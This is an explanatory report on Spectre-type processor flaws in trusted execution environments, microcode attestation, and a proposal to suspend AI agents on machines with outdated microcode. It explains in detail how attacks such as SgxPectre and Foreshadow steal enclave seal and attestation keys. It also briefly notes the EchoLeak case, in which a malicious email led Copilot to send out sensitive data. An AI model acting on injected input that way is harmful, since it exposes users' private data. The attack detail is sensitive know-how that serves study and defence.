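# Spectre-type flaws in trusted execution environments, microcode attestation and the suspension of AI agents

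## Trusted execution environments, microcode and attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program and its data from all other software on the machine, including the operating system. Companies use TEEs mainly in the cloud, where a customer's program runs on someone else's computer. Encryption protects data on disk and in transit, but an ordinary processor has to work on unencrypted data, which whoever administers the machine can read. A TEE is meant to prevent this. Its hardware also issues signed reports, called attestations, from which a remote party can learn what code is running inside the TEE and on what kind of processor.

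Flaws in the processor can undermine this protection. Spectre, the best known, is a class of flaws disclosed in 2018 that affects a wide range of processors, whether or not they contain a TEE. It lets an attacker infer secrets from the traces left by instructions that a processor ran ahead of time and then discarded. Researchers have since extracted secrets from several TEEs, including, in some cases, the keys that sign attestations. Vendors respond to many such flaws with updates to microcode, the low-level code inside the processor. These flaws matter more now that companies run AI agents in TEEs. The agents are programs built on a large language model that carry out tasks over many steps and hold the passwords and private data of the people they work for. One proposed safeguard is to check regularly which microcode each machine runs and suspend the agents on any machine with a known flaw.

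### What a TEE promises, and against whom

Computer scientists have no single agreed definition of a trusted execution environment (TEE). In *SoK*, Schneider, Masti and colleagues (2022) compared commercial and academic designs and found that most aim to provide some subset of four protections. The first lets a remote party verify that the protected program started in the right state. The second stops other software from reading or changing the program's data while it runs. The third gives the program a safe path to devices such as accelerators. The fourth stops unauthorised parties from reading what the program stores on disk, and only about a third of the designs address it.

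TEEs are unusual in the range of attackers they are meant to resist. Ordinary computer security relies on the operating system and, above it, the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. A TEE is designed on the assumption that both are hostile. Schneider and colleagues also count among the possible attackers another customer's software on the same machine, the firmware that starts the computer, plug-in devices, and anyone on site who attaches hardware to the wires between the processor and its memory. For a cloud customer, the possible attackers therefore include a dishonest administrator and an intruder who has taken over the provider's systems.

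The customer still has to trust the trusted computing base (TCB), which is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold: the processor, its microcode, its security firmware and the protected code itself. None of the four protections covers availability, so the owner of the machine can always switch it off.

Vendors exclude some attacks from their threat models, the documents that set out which attackers a product is supposed to withstand. No design in the survey defends against someone who opens the chip or tampers with its voltage or clock signals. Most commercial vendors also exclude side channels, the physical or timing effects of a computation from which an observer can infer its secrets. They advise programmers to use general countermeasures instead, such as code whose memory accesses do not depend on a secret. This is a large exclusion because Spectre leaks secrets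 through a side channel. In practice, vendors apply it less strictly and ship microcode to counter many of these leaks.

Intel has been firmer about interposers, circuit boards placed between processor and memory that record or alter the traffic. *TEE.fail* (2025), by researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extended an earlier interposer attack to servers with DDR5, the current type of memory, including Intel's Xeon 6 line. Intel responded that the work did not change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. A TEE protects much better against an owner with administrator rights than against one who can tamper with the hardware, so the common description of it as protection "even from the owner of the machine" needs qualification. Customers cannot count on a fix for an attack that the vendor has declared out of scope.

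### Enclaves, confidential virtual machines and GPUs

TEEs differ mainly in how much they enclose. An enclave protects one program or part of one. The leading example is Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX). *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of TEEs for AI agents, describes SGX as having the narrowest trust boundary of the six platforms it compares. An enclave contains little code that can go wrong, but developers have to split their applications and adapt the protected part.

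A confidential virtual machine protects a whole guest operating system and its applications, so existing software can run in it with few changes. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's is SEV-SNP. According to slides by Intel (2024), TDX gives each protected machine its own private memory key and uses access controls to keep the hypervisor from reading or modifying its memory. The TCB is larger than an enclave's because it includes the complete guest operating system.

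Neither design by itself covers the graphics processor (GPU), where large AI models usually run. Nvidia's confidential computing mode, introduced with its H100 chip, extends the protection to the GPU's memory and execution, so model weights and the intermediate results of a conversation can leave the CPU without becoming readable to the host.

Intel had already moved away from SGX on personal computers while promising "full steam ahead" on Xeon servers, but in October 2026 it announced that it would end SGX on Xeon too. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, the Diamond Rapids generation will be the last Xeon with SGX, and Intel will concentrate on TDX. Antipov (2026), in *Конец эпохи SGX* ("The end of the SGX era"), traces the decision to a strategy statement in Intel's newsroom and notes that Intel has published a guide for moving from SGX to TDX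 and confidential containers. Intel gives ease of deployment and customer demand as its reasons, and does not cite security.

SGX will still be in use for years. Jacobs reports in *Intel launches Xeon 6+ Clearwater Forest with 288 E-cores on 18A node* that the Xeon 6+ processors Intel launched in 2026 offer both SGX and TDX. Diamond Rapids is not due until 2027. Intel promises security updates for SGX platforms into the early 2030s. SGX servers used after that would presumably get no fixes for newly found flaws.

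Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, IBM Cloud, Alibaba Cloud and Volcano Cloud offer Intel's TDX. Its direct competitor is AMD's SEV-SNP. Intel (2026) claims that AMD reported 77% more vulnerabilities in its confidential computing firmware than Intel did between 2023 and 2025. This count comes from a competitor, and the number of reported flaws depends on how hard people look as well as on how many exist.

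Joint protection of the CPU and GPU looks less finished. Xeon 6 processors include Intel's mechanism for it, TDX Connect. Intel expected the supporting software and devices to be ready in late 2025, and Nvidia planned to support it on its Blackwell chips. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware still listed TDX Connect among the planned extensions, without a date.

### What microcode is and what an update can change

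Programs are written in a processor's instruction set, the list of operations available to software. In Intel and AMD's x86 processors, fixed circuits decode some instructions directly. For complex or rarely used instructions, the processor looks up a sequence of smaller steps, called microcode, in an internal read-only memory.

Nobody can rewrite the read-only memory in a finished chip, so a microcode update works as an overlay. *An Exploratory Analysis of Microcode as a Building Block for System Defenses* (2020) describes how the processor copies the new sequences into a small memory on the chip and sets match registers, each holding an address in the read-only memory. When the processor reaches one of those addresses, it jumps to the replacement. This lets the vendor change how an existing instruction behaves.

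Anyone who can issue microcode updates can control the processor. The older AMD chips studied in *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2019) verified updates with a checksum, which catches accidental damage but doesn't stop a forger who can compute a new one. Today the manufacturer signs each update, as Eclypsium's *Demystifying CPU Microcode* explains, and the processor is supposed to reject anything without a valid signature. AMD's Zen processors check signatures, but Openwall (2025) published details of a flaw in that check.

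An update does not stay in the processor. It disappears when the power goes off, and Intel therefore requires the machine to load it again at every start. Intel's *Microcode Update Guidance* sets out when this can happen:

- The processor can load the update before the first instruction of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine. Intel prefers this route.
- The BIOS can load it early, before main memory is ready. For SGX the BIOS has to load the same update again later, on every logical processor, or SGX may not be available.
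- The operating system can load a newer version shortly after it takes over, before it starts any applications or virtual machines.
- An administrator can load it while the system is at work, if a restart would cause too much disruption.

Loading microcode at runtime is risky. Yu, Petkov and Raj explain in *The Linux Microcode Loader* that two threads on one core share the microcode, so one thread may be executing an instruction while the other replaces the microcode. An update may also remove a feature that running software relies on, and there is no reliable way to mark an update as safe for runtime loading. Linux has disabled runtime loading by default since version 5.19. To install a fix, a cloud provider will often have to restart the machine and everything running on it.

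Intel has used microcode updates to add new controls to processors already in use, including a register that lets software restrict the speculation Spectre exploits. These updates do not change the circuits, and a new control may do nothing until the operating system or hypervisor uses it. Some components of an update take effect only if the machine loads it early enough, while the rest works normally. Two machines with the same microcode revision could therefore differ in what they are protected against. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) warns that updates through the operating system cannot fully resolve AMD's signature flaw, and that owners need a new BIOS from their machine's manufacturer.

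Any administrator can read the current microcode revision from a processor register. A remote customer has little reason to trust that reading, because it would come through the operating system, which the TEE is supposed to protect against.

### Attestation in four steps

Attestation relies on a signed report from the hardware rather than on information from the operating system. A party called the verifier checks the report against a policy and decides whether to trust the machine.

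The verifier first sends a challenge, typically a fresh random number, which the report must contain. Without this challenge, a dishonest operator could record a report while the machine was in good order and replay it months later.

The platform then measures the program by computing a cryptographic hash of its initial memory, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of that memory changes. A fingerprint from a corrupted tool would be worthless, and Schneider and colleagues describe a chain of measurements that guards against this. The chain begins at a root of trust, such as unchangeable code in the chip, and each component measures the next before handing over control. The attestation report can also include details of the TCB, such as security version numbers, which the vendor raises when an update fixes a security flaw.

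The platform then signs the report with its attestation key. A verifier can trace that signature back to the manufacturer through certificates, and Intel's *Services to Meet Today’s Heightened Security Demands* supplies third parties with the data they need to do this. Anyone who obtains an attestation key can sign a false report that passes every cryptographic test. Intel's slides describe TDX attestation as "leveraging SGX attestation", and Cheng, Ozga and colleagues (2023) treat SGX as one of the building blocks of TDX. A weakness in SGX's attestation can therefore affect TDX customers who have never written an enclave.

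Last, the verifier checks the signature and the random number, compares the measurement with the expected one, and checks whether the reported versions satisfy its policy. If they do, it might release a decryption key to the program or accept its results. The hardware doesn't dictate the policy, so a verifier can accept a machine with outdated microcode, whose report will still have a valid signature.

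Different parties can act as the verifier. Intel closed its older SGX attestation service on 2 April 2025, and Intel's *SGX Attestation Service Utilizing EPID* directed users either to Intel Trust Authority, a hosted verifier, or to software components for a different form of attestation. The blockchain project behind SecretVM, a commercial confidential virtual machine, has built Trust Authority into its product. Each SecretVM can return an Intel-signed token tied to the encrypted connection's certificate, so a customer can tell that the connection ends inside the attested machine. Secret Network Foundation's *Verification by Default* (2026) presents Intel as an independent appraiser with no operational stake in the workload. This is an improvement on a cloud provider vouching for its own servers, but Intel is still judging the soundness of a processor it designed.

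### Why an AI agent would run in a TEE

An agent gathers more secrets than a chatbot that answers single questions. Forough and colleagues list private context from many sessions, credentials for outside services and, in some deployments, the weights of a proprietary model. A cloud provider with access to the hypervisor can read all of this, or silently alter the results that a tool returns to the agent, whatever safeguards the application contains. Cryptographic methods that compute on data without revealing it would avoid the problem, but they make the work 100 to 10,000 times slower, which rules them out for interactive use of large models.

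The other reason is to prove which code is acting. This matters when a bank lets an agent make payments, or when an agent delegates a task to another company's agent. Attestation lets the bank check the code before handing over a credential. Raghuram Yeluri, a senior technologist at Intel, similarly argues in El Destape's *Computación confidencial* that TEEs can give agents verifiable identities, record their actions and confirm that they connect to the right tools and servers. Intel sells the technology, though the article concedes that it does not resolve every risk of AI.

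TEEs and attestation have considerable limits. A measurement describes the code at launch, but an agent's behaviour depends heavily on what it reads afterwards. In the EchoLeak exploit of 2025, a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out sensitive data without the user doing anything. A TEE would not have prevented this, because the email came in as ordinary input. An agent's external tools and storage are also often outside the TEE.

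Adoption of confidential computing is at an early stage. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the market research firm IDC in which 75% of organisations said they were adopting it, but only 18% had it in production. Those figures cover all uses, not only agents. They conclude that no broadly established framework yet protects a production agent from end to end.

### The proposal and its five assumptions

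Microcode attestation checks that a machine runs microcode with the required security version. The proposal is to do this at regular intervals on every machine that hosts agents. If a machine reports a version with a known flaw, or sends no valid report, the people responsible for its agents would suspend them by withdrawing the agents' keys and permissions and halting them until the machine passes attestation again.

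Much of what the proposal requires already exists. When a component of the trusted computing base (TCB) needs a security fix, Intel starts TCB recovery by adding newly signed components to the TCB. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* says that all relevant parties must then deploy them so that those who rely on the machine can check it through attestation. Under the proposal, an agent is ordered to stop if its machine fails this check. Whether that protects the agent's secrets depends on five assumptions.

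1. A microcode update removes the flaw. If the weakness lies where microcode cannot reach, a machine can pass the check and remain open to attack.
2. The report of the version is true. An attacker with a stolen attestation key, or with control over the component that reports the version, could claim a patch that is not there.
3. Verifiers change their policy promptly. A new version number stops nobody until verifiers begin to reject the old one.
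4. People can stop agents safely and replace their leaked secrets. An agent may be in the middle of a payment when the order comes, and halting it does not take back a password that an attacker has already copied.
5. The flaw is known. A check against a list of published flaws cannot catch one that only an attacker has found.

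## How Spectre leaks secrets from an enclave

Whether a microcode update removes a flaw depends on where the flaw lies. Spectre's two original variants, for example, need different repairs, and microcode supplies only one of them. Both variants exploit branch prediction, which nearly all fast processors use to save time.

### Branch prediction and transient execution

A processor works much faster than the memory it reads from. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced the flaw, puts the wait for a value from main memory at several hundred clock cycles. To shorten these waits, the processor keeps copies of recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip. A cache stores data in lines, typically of 64 or 128 bytes.

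Sometimes the next instruction depends on a value that hasn't arrived yet. A banking program, for example, may continue one way if an account holds enough money and another way if it doesn't. At such a fork, called a branch, the processor predicts the outcome from how earlier branches went, saves a copy of its registers (the values it is working on) and continues along the predicted path without waiting for the balance. This avoids most of the wait when the prediction is correct. Otherwise, the processor restores the saved registers and takes the other path.

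Researchers call the discarded work transient execution. It can run several hundred instructions ahead before the processor detects the wrong prediction. The processor then restores its registers but not its caches, so any line that a transient instruction fetched from memory stays in the cache. Chip designers had assumed that wrong predictions were harmless because the results never reach the program.

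An attacker can tell whether a line of memory is in the cache by timing a read of it. Kocher and colleagues used an existing technique called Flush+Reload, which works on memory that the attacker and victim share. The attacker removes a line from the cache, lets the victim run, and then times a read of the line. A fast read shows that the victim used the line in the meantime.

### Variant 1: bounds check bypass

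Programs routinely check that a requested position in a list exists before reading from it. In variant 1, the attacker makes the processor read from that position before the check finishes.

Slides by Kocher contain a worked example, roughly as follows. A program holds a list of eight bytes and a table with 256 places, spaced 512 bytes apart so that each lies in its own cache line. A caller supplies a position, and if it is within the list, the program reads the byte there and then reads the place in the table that corresponds to the byte's value. Elsewhere in the program's memory is a secret byte with the value 9.

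1. The attacker calls the program several times with valid positions, so that the processor learns to predict that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker makes sure that neither the length of the list nor any part of the table is in the cache.
3. The attacker asks for a position far beyond the end of the list, where the secret byte lies. The processor has to fetch the length from main memory before it can finish the check. Meanwhile it predicts success and carries on.
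4. The transient instructions read the secret, 9, and then place 9 in the table, which begins 9 × 512 = 4,608 bytes from the table's start. That line enters the cache.
5. The length arrives and the check fails. The processor discards the work, but the line stays in the cache.
6. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 places.

Suppose that a read takes about 40 cycles from the cache and about 300 from main memory. These are round figures for illustration, since real values vary between processors. The attacker might then measure this:

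| Place in the table | Time to read it, in cycles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 304 |
| 8 | 297 |
| 9 | 41 |
| 10 | 301 |
| 255 | 299 |

Only place 9 is fast, so the secret byte is 9. A byte has 256 possible values, so the table needs 256 places. Measuring them all once takes 255 × 300 + 40 = 76,540 cycles, or about 26 microseconds on a processor that runs at 3 billion cycles per second. That would allow at most about 39,000 bytes per second, before counting the time for the training calls. *Spectre Attacks*, the abridged version of the original paper by Kocher, Horn and colleagues, describes an unoptimised program that read about 10,000 bytes per second on an Intel laptop processor, with an error rate below 0.01%.

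The victim's own code reads the secret from memory it is allowed to access. A barrier that keeps other programs out therefore doesn't stop the attack, and an enclave's protection consists largely of such a barrier. Spectre also undermines the usual advice to write code whose memory accesses don't depend on a secret. A program can follow that advice on every path it is meant to take and still violate it on a path the processor takes by mistake.

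### Variant 2: branch target injection

An indirect branch jumps to an address that the program computes as it runs, so it can have many possible destinations. *Spectre is here to stay* (2019) gives the example of a routine that handles objects of several types and calls a different function for each. If the routine has repeatedly received objects of type A, the processor will predict the function for type A and may run it transiently on an object of another type.

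The processor keeps the destinations of recent branches in a branch target buffer. To save space, the buffer identifies a branch by only part of its address, so two branches in different programs can share an entry. In variant 2, the attacker creates a false entry by running jumps in their own program. When the victim reaches a branch that shares this entry, the processor looks it up and transiently jumps to the address the attacker chose.

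The attacker chooses a destination in the victim's existing code. It must be a gadget, a short run of instructions that reads memory and then accesses a second location whose address depends on what it read. The attacker then times reads to find which line is in the cache, as in variant 1. Kocher and colleagues point out that this works even if the victim's program has no bugs.

The variants differ in how the attacker trains the processor, and this largely determines who can repair them. In variant 2, predictions the processor learns from the attacker's program affect the victim's program, so a processor could prevent the attack by keeping each program's predictions separate. In the example of variant 1, the attacker trained the processor through ordinary calls to the victim's code, so separating the predictions would not have helped.

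### What a hostile operating system adds

In most research on Spectre, the attacker is an ordinary program without special rights. An enclave's attacker may be the operating system itself, which under SGX still controls interrupts and page tables, the records that map a program's addresses to physical memory. In *SGXPECTRE Attacks*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2018) assumed an attacker who could also modify and restart the operating system, launch the enclave at will and choose its inputs.

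This attacker can interrupt the enclave at any time. With frequent enough interrupts, the attacker can advance the enclave a step at a time and examine it at each stop. Each interrupt also makes the processor save the enclave's registers in enclave memory, where a Spectre attack can read them.

Page tables give the attacker finer control over where the enclave stops. The operating system can mark a page of memory as unavailable, and the enclave will halt when it needs that page. The attacker can choose a page that the enclave uses just before it handles a secret.

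Page tables also let an attacker repeat a step. *Selectively Delaying Instructions to Prevent Microarchitectural Replay Attacks* (Sakalis, Kaxiras and Själander, 2021) explains how an earlier attack, MicroScope, did this to SGX enclaves. The enclave tries to read from a page that the operating system has made unavailable. While the processor looks for the page, it transiently executes the instructions that follow, including the ones that leave a trace. When it finds that the page is unavailable, it discards the work and hands control to the operating system. A normal operating system would then supply the page, but a hostile one falsely reports that it has, so the enclave retries the read, fails and leaves the trace again.

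Side channels are noisy, because other programs use the same caches and interrupts disturb the timing. An attacker can average out the noise by measuring many times, but some secrets pass through an enclave only once, which used to protect them in practice. Sakalis and colleagues give traffic in the anonymity network Tor as an example. Replay removes this protection by letting the attacker repeat the measurement during a single pass. Suppose a secret bit changes a timing by 10 cycles on average, while random noise has a standard deviation of 100 cycles. A single measurement reveals almost nothing. The error of an average over *n* independent measurements is 100/√*n* cycles, so after 10,000 repetitions it is 1 cycle and the difference of 10 is clear.

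Replay works on correctly predicted instructions too, so many defences against Spectre don't affect it. It also doesn't depend on missing pages, since an attacker could use branch mispredictions instead. These cannot recur indefinitely, but an attacker can nest them so that each one multiplies the repetitions of the next. Sakalis and colleagues calculate that five such events, each used for one replay, give 32 runs when nested but only ten in sequence. They propose a defence that delays instructions which the processor has recently discarded and is about to run transiently again. In their evaluation the processor kept 97% of its normal performance, but the defence requires new hardware.

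### SgxPectre

Chen and colleagues, at Ohio State University, applied variant 2 to SGX within weeks of Spectre's disclosure. They called the attack SgxPectre. Its basic design has five steps:

1. The attacker trains the branch predictor from outside the enclave, so that the processor will mispredict a particular branch inside it.
2. The attacker arranges for the true destination of that branch to arrive slowly, which gives the transient instructions time to run.
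3. The attacker sets the processor's registers before entering the enclave. SGX leaves most of them unchanged on entry, so they can point the gadget at the secret.
4. The enclave runs. The gadget transiently reads the secret and touches a place in a table that depends on it.
5. The attacker times reads from the table.

The table lies outside the enclave, in ordinary memory that SGX enclaves can read, so the attacker could use the precise Flush+Reload technique. Earlier cache attacks on SGX had to use noisier methods and worked only if the enclave's normal memory accesses depended on a secret.

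The second step needed operating-system privileges. The branch was a return from a very short function, and the return address had been used so recently that it was always in the cache. Early attempts to clear it from the cache all failed. Chen and colleagues then used the page tables to halt the enclave just before the return, cleared the address and let the enclave continue.

To find out how many enclaves contained usable gadgets, the researchers built a tool to search the standard software libraries that developers use to write enclaves: Intel's own development kit, Rust-SGX and Graphene-SGX. It found gadgets in all three, even when the enclave itself did nothing. The program they attacked was a simple loop with no gadget of its own, and the attack worked through Intel's library. An enclave could therefore be vulnerable even if its developer's own code had no flaws.

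On a laptop with an Intel Skylake processor, the attack took 6.6 seconds per byte on average. Reading all 184 bytes of saved registers took between 7 minutes and about an hour. The gadget read four bytes at once, and a table with a place for every four-byte value would have more than four billion places, too many to monitor. The attacker therefore had to know three of the four bytes already and work out the last. This wasn't much of an obstacle in practice, because enclave memory contains unused areas with predictable contents. The attack could start there and move forward one byte at a time.

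SgxPectre is much slower than the original attack on ordinary programs, but it can still steal a cryptographic key, which is only a few dozen bytes long. Chen and colleagues targeted two kinds of key. The first was the seal key, with which an enclave encrypts data that it stores on disk. Intel's library places this key in memory during decryption and erases it afterwards. By withholding a memory page, the attacker could stop the enclave before the library erased the key, and then read it. The stolen key worked on any computer, so the attacker could decrypt the stored data elsewhere, or alter it and encrypt it again.

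The second was the attestation key. Intel's quoting enclave signed attestations with this key and kept it on disk in sealed form, so an attacker who stole the enclave's seal key could decrypt the attestation key. SGX at the time used anonymous group signatures, which prove that a report comes from some genuine processor in a large group without revealing which one. The attacker could therefore pose as any machine in the group, and could run an "enclave" as an ordinary program with readable memory while its owner received a valid signature. Foreshadow, disclosed later in 2018, obtained the same kind of key through a different flaw.

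### What Intel's attestation service answered

Intel had two responses. It issued microcode that restricted branch prediction, and its attestation service flagged processors that did not have it.

Chen and colleagues tested the microcode update by trying to train the predictor before the enclave started, while an interrupt had suspended the enclave, and from the second thread of the same processor core. Each method worked before the update and failed after it. Retpoline, a software-only repair that many operating systems used, would not have been enough for SGX because it replaces indirect branches with returns, which the processors in question could also mispredict.

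The update also raised the processor's security version number, from which SGX partly derives seal keys. A patched processor can still derive the older keys to open data sealed before the update, but a processor running old microcode cannot derive the newer ones. An attacker therefore cannot steal a key made after the fix by reinstalling the vulnerable microcode.

When an unpatched processor sent an attestation report, Intel's service returned the status GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE, which meant that the signature was correct but the trusted computing base was outdated. For most other problems, such as an invalid signature or a revoked key, Intel told developers in its documentation not to trust the enclave, but for this one it left the decision to them. Chen and colleagues argued that the status should mean "completely untrusted", because an attacker with a stolen key could produce a report with this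 status without running an enclave. They urged developers to set a minimum version.

This is good evidence for the proposal to check microcode and suspend agents. An attack on a TEE worked, an update stopped it in testing, and an attestation service could distinguish patched machines from unpatched ones. The protection failed only if the verifier ignored the warning, except that it could not protect secrets that had been on the machine before the update, since an attacker might already have copied them.

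### Variant 2 after 2018

*TONTOU*, a 2026 paper by Trujillo and Yan from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes why the repair for variant 2 has needed many revisions. The Retbleed attack broke retpoline. Newer Intel and AMD processors separate programs more strongly from the operating system's kernel, but Branch History Injection got around Intel's version by manipulating the record of recent branches rather than the stored destinations. Intel added ways to clear or isolate that record. Training Solo then caused mispredictions using only branches within the kernel.

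In August 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich presented Branch Privilege Injection. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Compromising Spectre v2 HW Mitigations By Exploiting BPRC (ETH Zurich)*, the attack works because the predictor records a branch's privilege level asynchronously. Trujillo and Yan explain that this delay let an attacker influence predictions in the kernel despite Intel's hardware separation. The most recent attack is Branch Target Reuse, which the VUSec research group disclosed on 29 September 2026. Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, reports that it targets the operating system kernel and just-in-time compilers, which browsers and other software use to translate programs into machine code as they run.

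These attacks concern ordinary kernels and applications. The processor handles an enclave's boundary separately, so they don't prove that an attacker could do the same to an enclave. But they make it unwise to treat variant 2 as solved. A microcode version is evidence of protection against the attacks that the vendor knew about when it issued the update.

### Variant 1 and the enclave's own code

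Programmers have to repair variant 1 in the program itself. Processor makers could in theory stop their chips from speculating past conditional branches, but *Speculative Buffer Overflows* (2018) calls this speculation the most important optimisation in such processors. It also describes a version of variant 1 in which the transient instructions write past the end of a list instead of reading past it.

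*You Shall Not Bypass* (2018) describes Intel's recommended repair, an instruction called LFENCE. When placed after a check, it makes the processor wait for the outcome before continuing. Programmers can also add instructions that replace an invalid position with a harmless one during a misprediction. Putting an LFENCE after every conditional branch would be simplest, but the program would lose much of the benefit of prediction, so programmers have to find the branches that an attacker could exploit.

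This is difficult. Intel published a white paper on the task, *Analyzing potential bounds check bypass vulnerabilities* (2018), and researchers have built tools for it, such as *SpecFuzz* (2019), which tests programs as they run. Early automated repairs did poorly. According to *ZeroLeak* (Tol and Sunar, 2023), Kocher wrote 15 short samples of vulnerable code to test a Microsoft compiler that was supposed to insert the fences automatically, and the compiler repaired two of them. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, decided against patching newly reported gadgets. They argued that most vulnerable code is hard to spot even for experienced security programmers, and that automated tests would probably miss variations.

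Tol and Sunar used language models to fix leaks. GPT-4, a 2023 model, fixed 97% of the leaks in their small benchmark, at a cost of $1.34 for 33 leaks. Current models are more capable and could presumably do better. The method depends on other tools to find the leaks, so it cannot repair a vulnerable branch that those tools miss.

A microcode update therefore does not remove the flaw for variant 1. An enclave can still leak through an unprotected check on a machine with the newest microcode and the highest security version number. The measurement in the attestation report is more useful, because a verifier who knows which release contains the repairs can refuse all earlier ones. But the measurement cannot show whether the programmers found every vulnerable branch. Finding them all is harder in a confidential virtual machine than in a small enclave, because the guest operating system adds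 far more branches to check.

### µSpectre: mispredictions inside microcode

Microcode can itself be the source of the problem, because it contains branches too, for example to check whether the caller may perform an operation. In *Analyzing and Exploiting Branch Mispredictions in Microcode*, Mosier, Nemati and colleagues (2025) found that every Intel design they tested, from small energy-saving cores to the large Golden Cove core, always predicted that a conditional branch in microcode would not be taken.

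This prediction is wrong whenever the branch is taken. If the branch leads to an error message for a forbidden operation, the processor initially skips the error and continues with the program's next instructions, which may transiently use data they should never have received. The attacker doesn't have to train the predictor because the prediction never changes.

Mosier and colleagues named this class of attacks µSpectre. They found that, on some Intel processors, several attacks previously classed as Spectre or the related flaw Meltdown were µSpectre attacks. They also found two new flaws on Goldmont, an older low-power core whose microcode other researchers had extracted and published. One leaks an internal buffer that software normally cannot read at any privilege level.

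Mosier and colleagues do not claim an attack on a TEE, so µSpectre's danger to enclaves remains unproven. It still complicates microcode attestation. The researchers designed a repair that sets sensitive values to zero after a misprediction, and they say Intel could deliver it to existing processors in a microcode update. They reported their findings to Intel in June 2024 and again in January 2025. Intel passed the report on to its partners, but by the time of the paper it had neither issued an update nor given the flaws an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

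Microcode cannot fix Variant 1. It could apparently fix most of the µSpectre flaws, but the vendor had not used it to do so. In both cases, a verifier has no higher version number to require.

### Interrupt Injection

In August 2026, Trujillo and Yan published an attack on the defences against variant 2. Many of these defences clear or isolate the branch predictor's state before the kernel uses it. MIT News describes the weakness as a gap, sometimes only a few instructions long, between clearing the state and using it. Trujillo and Yan found a way to make the processor run other code in this gap.

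The attack uses interrupts, which developers had generally considered a source of random noise in such attacks. An ordinary Linux program can set a timer to go off at a precise time, and the processor then stops what it is doing to run the kernel's interrupt handler. If this happens after the branch predictor has been cleared but before the kernel relies on it, the handler's own branches can put misleading information back into the predictor. The kernel then resumes and mispredicts.

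Trujillo and Yan tested four processors with the usual defences switched on. They first measured how reliably they could make an interrupt arrive during a chosen call to the kernel. They then counted how often an interrupt caused the misprediction they wanted in test code they had added to the kernel.

| Processor | Interrupts during the chosen call (best result) | Attempts that caused the misprediction |
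|---|---|---|
| AMD Zen 2 | 97% | 0.75% |
| AMD Zen 4 | 99% | 0% |
| Intel Cascade Lake Refresh | 11% | 0.037% |
| Intel Arrow Lake | 45% | 0.22% |

A program can make many attempts, so an attack can work despite the low success rates in the last column. On Zen 2, Trujillo and Yan built a complete attack against an unmodified Linux kernel. It combined the interrupts with an older AMD flaw called Inception and read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second, with 92% accuracy. It found the file that holds the system's password hashes in five of ten trials. A trial took 18 minutes on average. On Intel processors, they showed mispredictions but did not steal data, which would also require a suitable gadget in the kernel.

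All these experiments attacked the ordinary Linux kernel. Trujillo and Yan mention TEEs only when they discuss a variation that uses page faults instead of timers. The variation might suit an attack on SGX or on AMD's confidential virtual machines, because a hostile operating system or hypervisor can control page tables and ordinary programs cannot. They did not try it. The idea is plausible, given how well SgxPectre and MicroScope used page faults against enclaves, but that is a weak reason to suspend agents that are running normally.

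The vendors' responses would not help a verifier decide. Intel's security announcement *TONTOU* (2026) classes the behaviour with known problems that Intel's existing guidance covers. Intel plans no further guidance and says it has not observed a real-world, end-to-end attack on its processors. Trujillo and Yan object that the guidance doesn't mention interrupts and that Linux's default defences don't prevent the technique.

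AMD accepted that a fix was necessary. According to Xakep's *TONTOU-атака обходит защиту от Spectre v2 на процессорах AMD и Intel* (2026) ("TONTOU attack bypasses Spectre v2 protection on AMD and Intel processors"), AMD lists Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected and attributes the problem to how Linux implements the Safe RET defence. The attack failed on Zen 4, but Trujillo and Yan suspect that a refined version could succeed there.

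AMD's engineers made the repair in the Linux kernel on 2 June, two months before AMD's bulletin (The Hacker News, 2026). When an interrupt arrives in the gap, the patched kernel behaves as if the protective sequence had already finished and doesn't execute the vulnerable return. An administrator installs the repair with a normal operating system update, which doesn't change the microcode version. In a confidential virtual machine, the customer would have to update the guest kernel, and a verifier could learn of the repair only if the attestation measurement covers that kernel.

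## Leaks from processor buffers and the theft of attestation keys

In a Spectre attack, the attacker causes the processor to mispredict, and the victim's own code then reads the secret. Another family of flaws doesn't depend on the victim's code. The attacker requests data that is off limits or doesn't exist, and the processor supplies someone else's leftover data from a cache or an internal buffer. These attacks can work when the victim's program has no bugs or Spectre gadgets, and several of them work when the program isn't running.

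An enclave's developer can do little about such a flaw, so the vendor has to fix it, usually with a microcode update. Checking microcode versions should therefore be most useful for these flaws, but attackers have also used the flaws to steal the keys that sign attestation reports. Anyone with a stolen key can sign a report that lists any version.

### Foreshadow and the first-level cache

The earliest flaw of this kind, Meltdown, became public together with Spectre. It let an ordinary program read the memory of the operating system's kernel. The forbidden read causes an error, but vulnerable processors pass the data to the next transient instructions before they raise the error. Meltdown didn't work on SGX because, when outside software tries to read enclave memory, the processor raises no error and returns a dummy value instead of the data.

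*Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) describes a way around the dummy value. *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2019) explains the mechanism. The processor substitutes the dummy value only after it has found the page in the page tables, which the operating system controls. If the attacker marks the page as absent, the lookup fails early, but a vulnerable processor still forms a physical address from the invalid entry and searches for it in the first-level cache, the smallest and fastest cache of a core. If the data is there, transient instructions receive it and leave a trace that the attacker can time, as in Spectre.

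SGX encrypts an enclave's data in main memory, but the cache holds it unencrypted because the processor has to compute with it. SGX has little protected memory, so it lets the operating system move enclave pages out in encrypted form and bring them back later. When a page returns, the processor decrypts it and places all of it in the first-level cache. By swapping pages, an attacker can read the whole enclave while it isn't running, without waiting for it to load its secret.

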